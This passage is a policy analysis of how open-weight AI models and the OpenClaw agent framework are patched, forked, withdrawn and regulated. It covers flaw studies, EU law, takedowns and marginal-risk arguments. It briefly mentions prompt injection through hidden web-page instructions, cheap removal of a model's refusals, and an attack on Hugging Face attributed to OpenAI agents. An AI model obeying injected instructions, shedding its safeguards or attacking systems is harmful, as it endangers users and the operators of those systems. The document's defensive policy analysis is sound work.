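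SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives a different figure, 35.4%, probably because the totals kept changing while the scan ran. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that 63% of deployments were vulnerable, which presumably includes those with less serious weaknesses.

These figures only approximate how many copies CVE-2026-25253 affected. The 12,812 copies open to remote takeover may have been vulnerable through other flaws. The scan also missed copies that outsiders couldn't reach directly, which CVE-2026-25253 also affected. SecurityScorecard normally sees exposure fall after the first scan as people install patches, but the number of exposed OpenClaw copies kept rising because so many new users installed it.

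### Hundreds of advisories

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 602 security advisories for OpenClaw published over the 105 days from 31 January to 15 May 2026, an average of about 5.7 a day. At that rate, a fork that merged upstream changes every 30 days could be about 170 advisories behind just before each merge, and about 85 behind on an average day.

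Many of the flaws were serious. Zhang and colleagues could recover the vulnerable code for 446 of the advisories, and OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had rated 146 of these high or critical in severity. If the same proportion held for the 170, about 55 of them would be high or critical.

This is only a rough estimate, because maintainers may release a fix before they publish the advisory, as they did with CVE-2026-25253, and a fork may already contain the fix by then. A fork that has removed a feature may also not need fixes for it. The rate of advisories also varied widely. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 73 up to 16 February, then 150 in the last 12 days of the month, when maintainers were still merging patches for the earlier ones.

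A fork's maintainer can adopt the new upstream release or copy only the change that fixes the flaw. Copying the fix is less likely to break a heavily modified fork, but the maintainer has to find the right change. Zhang and colleagues couldn't find the fix for 130 of the 602 advisories, even with a public vulnerability database.

Scanning the fork's own code is a poor substitute for following the advisories. Zhang and colleagues tested two standard scanning tools on 217 of the flaws. The tools flagged 21.7% and 13.8% of them, rising to 66.8% and 75.1% with extra rules written for agent programs. These figures are generous because the researchers counted any warning in a file that the fix later changed as a success. When the researchers ran the improved tools on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were real.

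### Products built on OpenClaw

Some companies sell products that contain OpenClaw under another name. The Chinese security company 360 examined OpenClaw and ten derivatives and confirmed 23 flaws, 19 of them in the derivatives. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) describes one business product, which it doesn't name. The product's latest version at the time included an OpenClaw component with a known but unpatched flaw that let outsiders bypass its access checks.

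The delay had ordinary causes. Some products include OpenClaw as a compiled binary, which their developers can't easily repair. Downstream developers often get no advance warning of a flaw, so they start work when the upstream patch comes out, and then have to package, test and distribute a new version. If they have customised OpenClaw heavily, the new release may also break their own features. Their customers may not know that an OpenClaw advisory concerns them.

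360 found that programs that imitate OpenClaw's design without using its code often repeat its mistakes. In one project written from scratch, the filter meant to stop the agent from reaching private network addresses had the same kind of gap that OpenClaw had already fixed. Developers of such a program can't merge OpenClaw's patch, so they have to read the advisory, recognise the mistake in their own code, and write a separate fix.

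360 sells security services and used the study to demonstrate its own flaw-finding agent, so it had reasons to stress the danger. It did report every flaw to the developers and to China's national vulnerability databases. The study's sample is too small to show what share of derivatives are out of date.

### Unpatched forks in ordinary software

Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) conducted a much larger study of open-source software in general, *Did You Forkget It?*. They looked for forks that lacked a fix already published elsewhere, using Software Heritage, an archive of public code that records which changes projects share. They presumed that a fork was still vulnerable if its history contained the change that introduced a flaw but not the one that fixed it.

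The study started from 7,162 projects with known flaws and found 2.2 million forks that had contained one of these flaws at some point. In 1.7 million of them (77.7%), the latest version still appeared to lack a fix. But most of these are probably abandoned or personal copies. Only 1,364 had more than 100 stars and more than 10 forks of their own.

Lefeuvre and colleagues then narrowed the search to serious flaws in popular, active forks and checked 195 cases by hand, each pairing one fork with one flaw. They confirmed that the fix was missing in 135 cases, or 69%. In the others, the maintainers had fixed the flaw in a way that the automatic search didn't recognise. One fork accounted for 100 of the 195 cases, and without it and another outlier, the confirmed share was 60%. Neither percentage applies to the 1.7 million, because the 195 cases weren't a random sample. A missing fix also doesn't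 prove that anyone could exploit the flaw.

The researchers notified the maintainers and received 13 replies, nine of which confirmed the flaw. The developers of a Sony version of the Linux kernel for Xperia phones fixed theirs within days. Most of those who replied agreed that their fork was vulnerable but said they lacked the people to fix it. Warnings alone are therefore not enough, but they would help because vulnerability databases usually track only the original project and a few well-known forks.

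### Whether users install the fix

After a maintainer merges the fix, users still have to install it. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do so with Ollama, a program for running downloaded models locally, which OpenClaw can use. For a year from February 2025, the researchers scanned the internet daily for publicly reachable Ollama servers and recorded each server's version.

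The researchers followed five flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses running a version older than the fix had upgraded by the end of the study, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. Meanwhile, 882 to 1,796 new addresses appeared running versions without the fix.

A falling share of vulnerable copies doesn't show that people are installing patches. For a flaw fixed in version 0.12.4, the share of servers with an older version fell from 61% to 41% in about two months, mostly because old servers went offline and new ones started with newer software.

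These rates probably understate how often Ollama users update. A server that upgraded and moved to a new address would count as one disappearance and one arrival. People who leave a server open to the whole internet may also be less careful than most. Xu and colleagues suggest working through hosting providers, since ten of them accounted for 47% of the observations and could warn their customers.

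### Why weights are harder to fix

Programmers can fix many flaws in an agent program by changing a few lines, and version-control tools can often apply the same change to a fork if the surrounding code is still similar. But if a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, that behaviour comes from a huge number of weights acting together, and usually nobody can identify a few to correct. The developer has to train the model further or train a new one, check that the fault has gone and that nothing else has got worse, and then release a new set of files.

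A developer could try to publish the correction as a difference between the two releases. If x₀ is the original set of weights and x₀′ the corrected one, the difference is

δ = x₀′ − x₀

The maker of a variant v could then try v + δ. Researchers have changed models' behaviour by adding such differences, but the method isn't a reliable way to patch a model. The developer tested x₀′, not v + δ, and the variant's own training may have changed how the weights work together. v and δ must also have the same shape, so the method doesn't work on a merge that stacks layers from different models.

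The safer way is to remake the variant from the corrected release. This is easy for someone who only compressed the original. Someone who fine-tuned it needs to have kept the training data and settings, and has to pay for the computing again. Someone who merged several models needs a corrected version of every parent that had the flaw. Each new variant then needs new safety tests.

Suppose the laboratory in the invented case finds such a flaw and releases corrected weights. Both parents of the merged model were fine-tuned from the original, so both may have the flaw. The third person may not be able to repeat the merge with corrected parents, because the modifier may have disappeared and the owner of the other parent may not have updated it. The company selling access could pay someone to redo the work, but that would require training data that the two owners may not have published.

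Ordinary licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people keep running the old weights indefinitely after a corrected model is released. Some OpenRAIL licences require reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but few models have such a term. Someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals has no reason to adopt a release that is harder to misuse.

There is little evidence on how often people replace weights. In Xu and colleagues' scans, the default Llama 3 model appeared on 360 of 362 days. It made up 2.8% of all model listings over the year, close to the 3.5% for the default version of Llama 3.2, a later release. A listing shows that a model is installed, not that anyone uses it, and the scans didn't measure what happens after a developer announces a dangerous flaw.

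A change to the agent program can sometimes limit the damage from a flaw in the model's weights. If a model is easily fooled by hidden instructions, the program can require a person's approval before it runs a command. Other forks can merge this change because it is ordinary code, but it doesn't protect people who run the same model with a different program. Approval steps can have flaws too, and Li and colleagues list four in OpenClaw's.

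### Getting fixes back to the original project

People who maintain a fork also find flaws, and sharing their fixes helps the original project and other forks. OpenClaw has the permissive MIT licence, so the maintainer of any fork can use an upstream fix, even in a closed product, provided they keep the notices. But a company that fixes its own fork can keep the fix to itself. Steinberger told GitHub that contributing back "instead of just maintaining a fork and not caring" is not the default for companies.

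Copyleft gives upstream maintainers a better chance of seeing a fix made in a fork. If OpenClaw were under the AGPL, anyone entitled to the source of a company's modified version could send that source to the upstream maintainers, who could use it under the same licence.

Copyleft's duty to share source doesn't include a duty to report flaws. A company under that duty must provide its source to its users, but not to the upstream maintainers, and it needn't explain which of its changes fixes a security flaw. Copyleft also doesn't require anyone to merge a fix that already exists.

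When a fork and the original project use different licences, it can be possible to copy fixes in only one direction. An AGPL fork of an MIT program can use the original's fixes, but the original project can't copy the fork's fixes and release them under MIT unless their authors agree. Its maintainers can still read a fix to understand the problem and then write their own.

When someone does offer a fix, an overworked maintainer has to notice it. GitHub reports that OpenClaw received thousands of proposed changes. Some contributors used automated tools to submit hundreds at once, and others copied existing proposals to build a reputation with the project. The maintainers now use AI tools to help with reviews, and they ask contributors for evidence that they have tested their changes.

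### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than either kind of licence. Lefeuvre and colleagues note that it holds manufacturers responsible for security faults in the software they reuse. A manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product with digital elements, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw in the EU would normally be a manufacturer. The Act can also cover software supplied free of charge if the supplier makes money from it in other ways.

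The Act requires manufacturers to:

- check the security of the components they use, including open-source ones, and keep a list of at least the main ones
- fix flaws without delay and supply security updates free of charge for a support period, normally at least five years
- turn on automatic security updates by default where this suits the product
- report a flaw they find in a component to whoever maintains it, and share the code of any fix they have written
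- warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, give more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available

The duty to share fixes with a component's maintainer applies even if the component has a permissive licence. This duty could help OpenClaw more than switching to the AGPL would, because fixes must go directly to the people who can merge them.

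Most of these duties haven't started. The Act has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, including flaws in products they were already selling. The other duties apply from 11 December 2027, to products that reach the market from that date and to older ones that change substantially after it. The seller of an out-of-date OpenClaw product has to report an attack that exploits it, but the Act doesn't yet require the seller to supply an update. Once it does, authorities will be able to fine manufacturers up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

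The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer. A steward has to adopt a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop, but it can't be fined. The duties in the article on stewards apply from December 2027, but it is less clear whether the stewards' reporting duty began earlier, when the manufacturers' did.

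The OpenClaw Foundation may well be a steward. Volunteers who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for have no duties under the Act, and neither do people who publish a fork purely as a hobby. Many of the neglected forks that Lefeuvre and colleagues found probably have maintainers of this kind.

It is unclear whether the Act covers weights published on their own, because it defines software as "computer code", which may not describe a file of numbers. A model inside a commercial program would be part of a product, so the manufacturer would have to deal with security flaws in it, by replacing the weights if necessary. The company in the invented case only sells access over the internet, so its service may fall outside the Act unless the company also supplies an app that depends on the service.

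## Withdrawing or shutting down a harmful variant

A fix protects only the people who install it. If nobody can repair a variant, or its maker wanted it to be harmful, the alternative is to take it out of use. People call this shutting the model down, but that can mean any of four aims:

1. *Stop new downloads*, so that nobody else gets the file from a particular site.
2. *Stop hosted use*, so that companies no longer run the model for customers.
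3. *Stop a running copy*, such as an agent that someone is using to attack a network.
4. *Remove every copy*, including those on private machines.

The developer of a closed model can usually end all use of it by cutting off access. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to the model, which took it out of circulation because nobody else could download the weights. With an open-weight model, withdrawing it and shutting it down depend on different people.

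| Aim | Who can act | By what power | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new downloads | Uploader, storage platform, court | Deleting the page, platform rules, copyright notice, court order | Minutes to days after someone decides to act | Copies already downloaded or on other sites |
| Stop hosted use | Company running the model, its cloud provider, regulator, court | Control of the servers, cloud contract, legal order | Minutes for the company, often weeks or more for an order | Other hosts and private copies |
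| Stop a running copy | Owner of the machine, cloud provider, police | Control of the machine, account suspension, warrant | Minutes on a known rented machine, otherwise as long as it takes to find it | Any backup of the file |
| Remove every copy | Nobody | None that reaches unknown holders | Not achievable | Not applicable |

### What happened to the copies

Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent. Each person who downloads a torrent can supply pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to remove. Meta's takedown requests could get copies removed from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, but they did not stop people from sharing the torrent.

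Within weeks, programmers could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca. Stanford soon closed its public demonstration of Alpaca because of its cost and weak content filters. This ended access to the hosted version, but other people had already made their own versions by following Stanford's published method.

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had missed a toxicity test the company required before release. By then other people had copies and uploaded them again. The published versions were under the Apache 2.0 licence, so the new uploads were lawful if they kept the required notices. Hosting companies kept selling access to the largest published version long afterwards. It isn't clear that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, but a prompt withdrawal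 by a large company did little more than remove the official page.

Removing a model from one site sometimes only moves it to another. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face.

Other removals block only one way of accessing a model. Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* mentions that South Korea temporarily pulled DeepSeek's chatbot from the country's app stores over allegations that the company had sent users' data to China without consent. This stopped people from installing the app, but DeepSeek's weights were available from other sites.

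#### Taking down a network of forks

Code is easier to remove than weights in one respect, because GitHub records which repositories are forks of which. But under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, which follows US copyright law, disabling a repository doesn't automatically disable its forks, because they belong to other users, who may have changed the code or have a different right to use it. The copyright owner has to identify each fork in the takedown notice. If the repository and its forks total more than 100, the owner can instead swear that they have reviewed a representative number and believe that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent. GitHub may then disable them all.

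Anthropic has used this rule at least twice. In March 2025, GitHub applied an Anthropic notice to a network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). Later, Anthropic accidentally shipped the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in an update, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that copies spread on GitHub within hours. GitHub processed a takedown of about 8,100 repositories. According to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a repost of a PC Mag story, Anthropic then cut its request to one repository and 96 forks. A network takedown is fast, but it can disable repositories that the copyright owner does not want removed.

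GitHub accepts takedown notices only for copyright complaints, so they would rarely work against a harmful fork of open-source code. They could be used against copies of Claude Code because it was proprietary. OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone delete its approval step, so its maintainers would have no infringement to report. Owners of model weights would also have to claim a copyright that may not exist.

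A user can also dispute a notice. GitHub then restores the files unless the owner shows within 10 to 14 days that it has filed a lawsuit.

#### Removals under a platform's own rules

A platform can disable a harmful repository without a copyright complaint. In spring 2026 Hugging Face disabled one that impersonated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model for removing personal information from text. The copy's description was almost identical to the original's, but its installation script put password-stealing malware on Windows machines. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the count to make it look trustworthy. Security researchers then found six more repositories with a similar script.

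The malware fetched its instructions from a web page and its main program from a remote server, so defenders could interrupt an attack by blocking either one, even after the victim had downloaded the files. They cannot stop a harmful variant this way, because model weights need no outside connection once they are on a machine.

Platforms don't always enforce their rules. Hugging Face prohibits sexual images of people without their consent. In June 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Spaces, a feature that lets users run tools on Hugging Face's servers. It gave each tool an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited checked their outputs.

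AI Forensics also published an image-editing Space that collected requests without producing images. It received 1,081 requests in a week, and 73% were sexual, although nothing in its labels suggested adult use. Hugging Face was running the offending tools, so it could have switched them off directly.

### Why the size of a model matters

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Interconnected. Their size isn't a serious obstacle to copying, because the download takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

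Running the model is much harder, because a computer has to keep almost all the weights in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. RUSI estimates that this requires eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or the equivalent, which cost roughly £220,000–260,000 to buy or £31,000–34,000 a month to rent. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight have about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and working data.

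A small model needs far less. The memory for the weights is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For 8 billion weights at 4 bits each, that is

8×10⁹ × 4 ÷ 8 = 4×10⁹ bytes

or 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Removing the safeguards from a model of this size is cheap too. RUSI cites Palisade Research, which did it to Meta's Llama 3 8B in about five minutes for less than a dollar.

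Most people who use K3 therefore rely on a host, and a court or regulator can order a host to stop. Moonshot may also have some control over large hosts, because they need its agreement to offer the model. Nobody has comparable control over a model that runs on millions of private machines.

High costs don't exclude organised criminals, however. At RUSI's monthly rate, the chips for K3 cost a little over £1,000 a day. Anyone who rents them has an account that the cloud provider can suspend, and probably a payment record, but the provider may not know which model the customer is running. People can also run a large model slowly on cheaper hardware, or distil some of its abilities into a smaller one.

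Hosting companies do not necessarily monitor how their models are used. RUSI reviewed the public documentation of five companies that run open-weight models for others: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI. None described a mandatory safety filter outside the model that checks every request and answer, though some offered filters that customers could switch on. A user blocked by one host can look for another with weaker checks, so ending hosted use of a harmful model requires every host to stop running it.

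### Finding and stopping one machine

An agent program can often be stopped without changing or deleting its files. If it sends its requests to a hosted model, the host can close the account it uses. The owner of any service the agent has logged into can cancel its access tokens, the stored credentials that let it in without a password. An agent that runs its own copy of a model could still generate new actions after losing those tokens, but would have fewer ways to carry them out.

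If a criminal runs a model entirely on their own hardware, someone has to find the machine to shut the model down. RUSI notes that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models, where the developer can see the accounts. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia using ChatGPT. People who run a model themselves have little contact with companies that might notice a crime. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely, so that police, researchers and companies have guidance and working relationships ready.

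The main statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, lets police obtain communications data, such as who contacted a service and when, from telecommunications operators. The Act defines these operators broadly, but it isn't obvious that a company running a model for customers is one. Police can also hack into equipment under a warrant approved by a senior judge. That power is for obtaining information, so they would probably need an ordinary search warrant to seize the machine once they had found it. If the suspect had a backup elsewhere, seizing the machine would stop only the copy on it.

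These powers all apply after publication. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the UK government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that its AI Security Institute thought might help people develop weapons of mass destruction. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that AI should be regulated at the point of use and referred to powers in sector-specific laws, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When people use weights at home, regulating at the point of use would mean regulating private computers.

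### Withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

The European Commission has more direct powers over a model's provider. As the European Commission's *Article 93* sets them out, in a copy of the AI Act that includes the July 2026 amendments, it may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the provider's ordinary duties, such as those on documentation and copyright
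- measures to reduce a systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

For the second kind, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts for this evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. The text on withdrawal and recall doesn't mention an evaluation, but the Commission would find it hard to justify such a drastic measure without one.

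Before the Commission requests a measure under Article 93, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, but Article 93 sets no deadline for the provider to act.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about safety and security and others about copyright and training data. These requests are an early step, well before any withdrawal of a model, and people can copy published weights in hours.

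#### What a recall can mean for copied files

If a developer recalled a model's weights the way a car maker recalls a faulty car, a user could send the file back and still have a copy.

A provider could arguably comply with the Act even if some copies survived, because the Act defines both recall and withdrawal by the aim of a measure. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of an AI system, or aiming to take it out of service or disable its use. A withdrawal is any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A provider might delete its own pages, ask platforms to remove copies, tell every host and business customer it knows of to stop, and publish the hashes of the affected files so that others could recognise them.

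The definitions of recall and withdrawal have two gaps. First, they refer to AI systems, whereas Article 93 is about models, so the Commission would have to apply them by analogy. The 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. Second, the definitions do not cover every copy. A recall concerns systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A withdrawal concerns supply in the course of a commercial activity, so it may not cover a hobbyist who re-uploads the file.

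National authorities have a similar power over finished AI systems that break the Act's rules and present a risk. They can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall such a system within 15 working days at most. They also share enforcement of the new EU ban on systems for making intimate images without consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps from spreading. These companies can make such apps harder to find and install, but none of the services is mainly a place to download model weights.

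### How SB 1047 drafted a shutdown duty

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have a way to shut them down before training began. An early draft defined a full shutdown in a way that could have covered every copy of a model and everything made from it. Legislators narrowed the definition after developers of open-weight models objected.

The bill's final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". A developer that published its weights would have had to be able to turn off the copies on its own servers, but not those on other people's servers. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure that relied on the model.

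Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had a separate duty. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the company would have needed to be able to shut down the resources that customer was using to train or run models. This could have stopped some copies that the original developer couldn't, but only those running on very large rented clusters.

The idea of requiring a shutdown capability has come back since the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that US lawmakers are proposing an "AI kill switch" that would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models when facing severe risks. For published weights, any such proposal has to settle whose copies the switch must reach, a question SB 1047's drafters also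 faced. A developer could build a switch into an agent program, but if the program is open source, anyone who forks it can remove the switch.

### Whether a ban on published weights is futile

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, says that these models cannot be recalled once released. Many people conclude that banning a published model would be pointless. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them."

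MacCarthy compares this to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law, and he thinks the bans still do good. He also disputes that a banned model would be easy to get. Most people would need a platform such as Hugging Face to download it, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, all of which are subject to US law. A ban would push the model into the underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies and users wouldn't want to use.

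He accepts that offshore hosts are a real gap. To address it, he proposes cooperating with other countries, especially China, on narrow, technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks the United States would have more influence in talks on these risks if it required every model sold in the country, open or closed, to meet safety rules.

How much a partial ban helps depends on the harm. Many people who make sexual images of a classmate or colleague have little skill and would give up if the tools were hard to find. If a ban stopped 90% of them, there would be far fewer victims.

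A ban offers less protection against a catastrophe that a single group could cause. Suppose ten groups want a model for a biological attack, and a ban has an independent 90% chance of stopping each one. On average, one group would get the model instead of ten, but the probability that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real figure could well be higher, because the most capable groups are the hardest to stop. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, similarly expects that restricting access won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors, and adds that restrictions may favour large AI companies.

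A ban would also take models away from people who use them for defence. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the safeguards on leading American models blocked the analysis. Straight Arrow reports that the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. MacCarthy would ban only models that had failed a safety assessment, but models with strong hacking skills might be both the most likely to fail and the most useful to defenders.

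A US ban on downloading might also fail in court. According to Interconnected, former Biden administration official Peter Harrell has suggested that downloading open weights might count as a transfer of "information", which is exempt from some of the government's powers over foreign transactions. Restrictions on hosts that have a contract with the developer, as Kimi K3's large hosts do, would be easier to defend. That fits MacCarthy's case for a ban, which rests mostly on platforms and clouds.

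### The invented case

Suppose that after the father's poisoning, everyone involved except the third person agrees that the merged model should go.

The hosting site can disable the third person's page the same day. It can also block exact re-uploads by their hash, but compressing the model changes the hash. To recognise a compressed copy, the site would need to compare weights. If the site asked for a legal reason to act, the best complaint would come from the owner of the second parent model, because the third person left out that model's list of forbidden uses.

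A company selling access to a harmful variant can stop within minutes, and has good reason to once it faces a claim for compensation. If it refuses, its cloud provider may suspend its account, or a court may order it to stop. Its customers could then look for another host running the same variant, or download a surviving copy.

None of this affects the people running the merged model at home. The model is small enough for private machines, and the company has no record of these users. Police could stop one of them if they found that person while investigating another crime, but nobody could count or remove the remaining copies.

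The Commission might be unable to have the merged model withdrawn, because Article 93 applies to providers and the merged model may not have one. The laboratory is probably a provider, so the Commission could ask it to withdraw the original model. That would remove the version that still refused to suggest a dangerous dose, while the merged copies would work as before.

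## Choosing release terms before publication

The laboratory in the invented case lost its power to withdraw the model on the day it published the weights, because a developer can't take back copies other people have made. If the laboratory had kept the model on its own servers for a year, it could still have published it afterwards. This doesn't mean developers should always wait, because waiting has drawbacks for users and researchers, and a competitor may publish a similar model anyway.

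### Five ways to release a model

| Release | What the developer can still do afterwards | Users | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Monitor use, change safeguards, close accounts, withdraw the model, publish the weights later | Need no hardware, but depend on the developer | Mostly limited to questions and answers |
| Weights for vetted recipients | Refuse new applicants, enforce contracts, publish more widely later | Approved users can run the model privately; others get nothing | Approved researchers can study the weights; others can't check their results |
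| Weights under a use-restricted licence | Make legal claims against people it can identify, stop its own downloads, publish a replacement | Can modify and run the model, within limits that may be unclear | Full technical access, if the terms allow their tests |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Stop its own downloads, publish a replacement | Almost complete freedom and a choice of hosts | Full technical access |
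| Delayed release of an older model | Everything until publication, then whatever the licence allows | Get a weaker model, later | Full access to a model that is no longer among the best |

Hosted access can let researchers do more than ask a model questions. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to NTIA on Open Models* (2024), advice to a US government agency, suggests letting outsiders fine-tune a closed model in a controlled setting. A researcher could then test how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals without having the weights. The developer would still decide who gets access and could watch what they do, which is a drawback if the results might embarrass it.

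Giving weights to vetted recipients works only as long as every recipient keeps them private. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA models, and the weights leaked in about a week. A developer today could plant a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy, which might identify the source of a leak but wouldn't reverse it.

The two kinds of public licence give people the same files, so they differ only in law. A use-restricted licence may give the developer a legal claim against violators it can find, but it puts off some careful companies. A permissive licence costs the developer income because anyone may sell access to the model, though users benefit from that competition. In July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest rival host charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

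The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer that finds a problem after publication can still halt downloads to slow the model's spread, and release a safer replacement to make the old model obsolete sooner. The replacement should attract people who want the best model they can get, but it won't deter those who want the old one because of its fault.

A developer that hosts a model for a year before publishing its weights may learn how customers misuse it and which safeguards fail. It won't learn everything, because customers of a hosted service can't retrain the weights however they like. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so a closed model published after a year would probably be weaker than models people could already download. Publishing it would therefore add little danger, though it would also give users little they didn't already have. The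 leading American laboratories mostly keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

### Marginal risk

A model that can help criminals adds little danger if they can already download another that helps them just as much. The marginal-risk test therefore compares two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

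Suppose the laboratory estimates that criminals using existing downloadable models will carry out 20 serious cyberattacks in the coming year. Its staff modify both their own model and the best existing open-weight models as an attacker would, then compare the results. They conclude that publishing their model would raise the number of attacks to 21. The marginal risk is one additional attack a year, an increase of 5%, even if criminals use the new model in most of the 21.

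The added risk from a release depends heavily on what else criminals could use. A closed model with the same skills reduces that added risk only to the extent that criminals can get the same help from it despite its safeguards. If a competitor will publish an equally capable model in two months anyway, the laboratory's release adds only two months of extra attacks, or one sixth of an attack at a rate of one a year. But the competitor can make the same calculation about the laboratory, and each may then publish because it expects the other to.

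Small additions also accumulate. Suppose ten developers publish in turn, and each model raises the number of attacks by 5% over what it was just before. After the tenth release there are

20 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 33 attacks a year

Every developer passed a 5% test, but together they raised the number of attacks by 63%. OpenAI's researchers warned of this kind of effect when they tested gpt-oss, even though one of their reasons for publishing it was that it had only a small advantage over existing open models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls the comparison with existing models a "moving target" and objects that OpenAI relied on its own framework without external oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Those models then became part of the baseline for the next developer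 to publish.

One remedy is to measure every release against the models available on a fixed date, or to set an absolute limit on dangerous capability. But once one developer has published a model above a fixed limit, others that obey the limit give up the benefits of publishing and may prevent very little harm. This is the best argument for the marginal test, though the same reasoning applies to benefits. If a new model adds almost no risk because similar ones exist, users may also gain little from it, unless it is cheaper, more secure or released under better terms.

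Using both tests seems better than using only one. A developer could ask how much risk its model adds to that from existing models, and whether the total has reached a level it considers unacceptable. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered approach, in which developers would open a model only with credible evidence that they could control its risks. Özcan and colleagues would make the conditions stricter as models become more capable, and might eventually reserve some weights for verified users and approved purposes.

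Someone also has to estimate the risk before the model is public. NTIA, the US agency that received the working group's advice, argued in a later report that the capabilities of closed models are good indicators of what open models will be able to do. The government could use tests of closed models as advance notice, but a four-month lag leaves it little time to act.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

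Publishing a model would be less risky for a developer that could build in safeguards that survive modification. Ordinary refusal training doesn't, because a model trained not to answer a question may still contain the answer. Researchers have tried to make that information harder to obtain.

#### Filtering the training data

The developer removes documents on a hazardous subject from the training text and trains the model on the rest. An attacker then can't get the missing knowledge by removing the model's refusals. They have to find suitable text and train the model on it.

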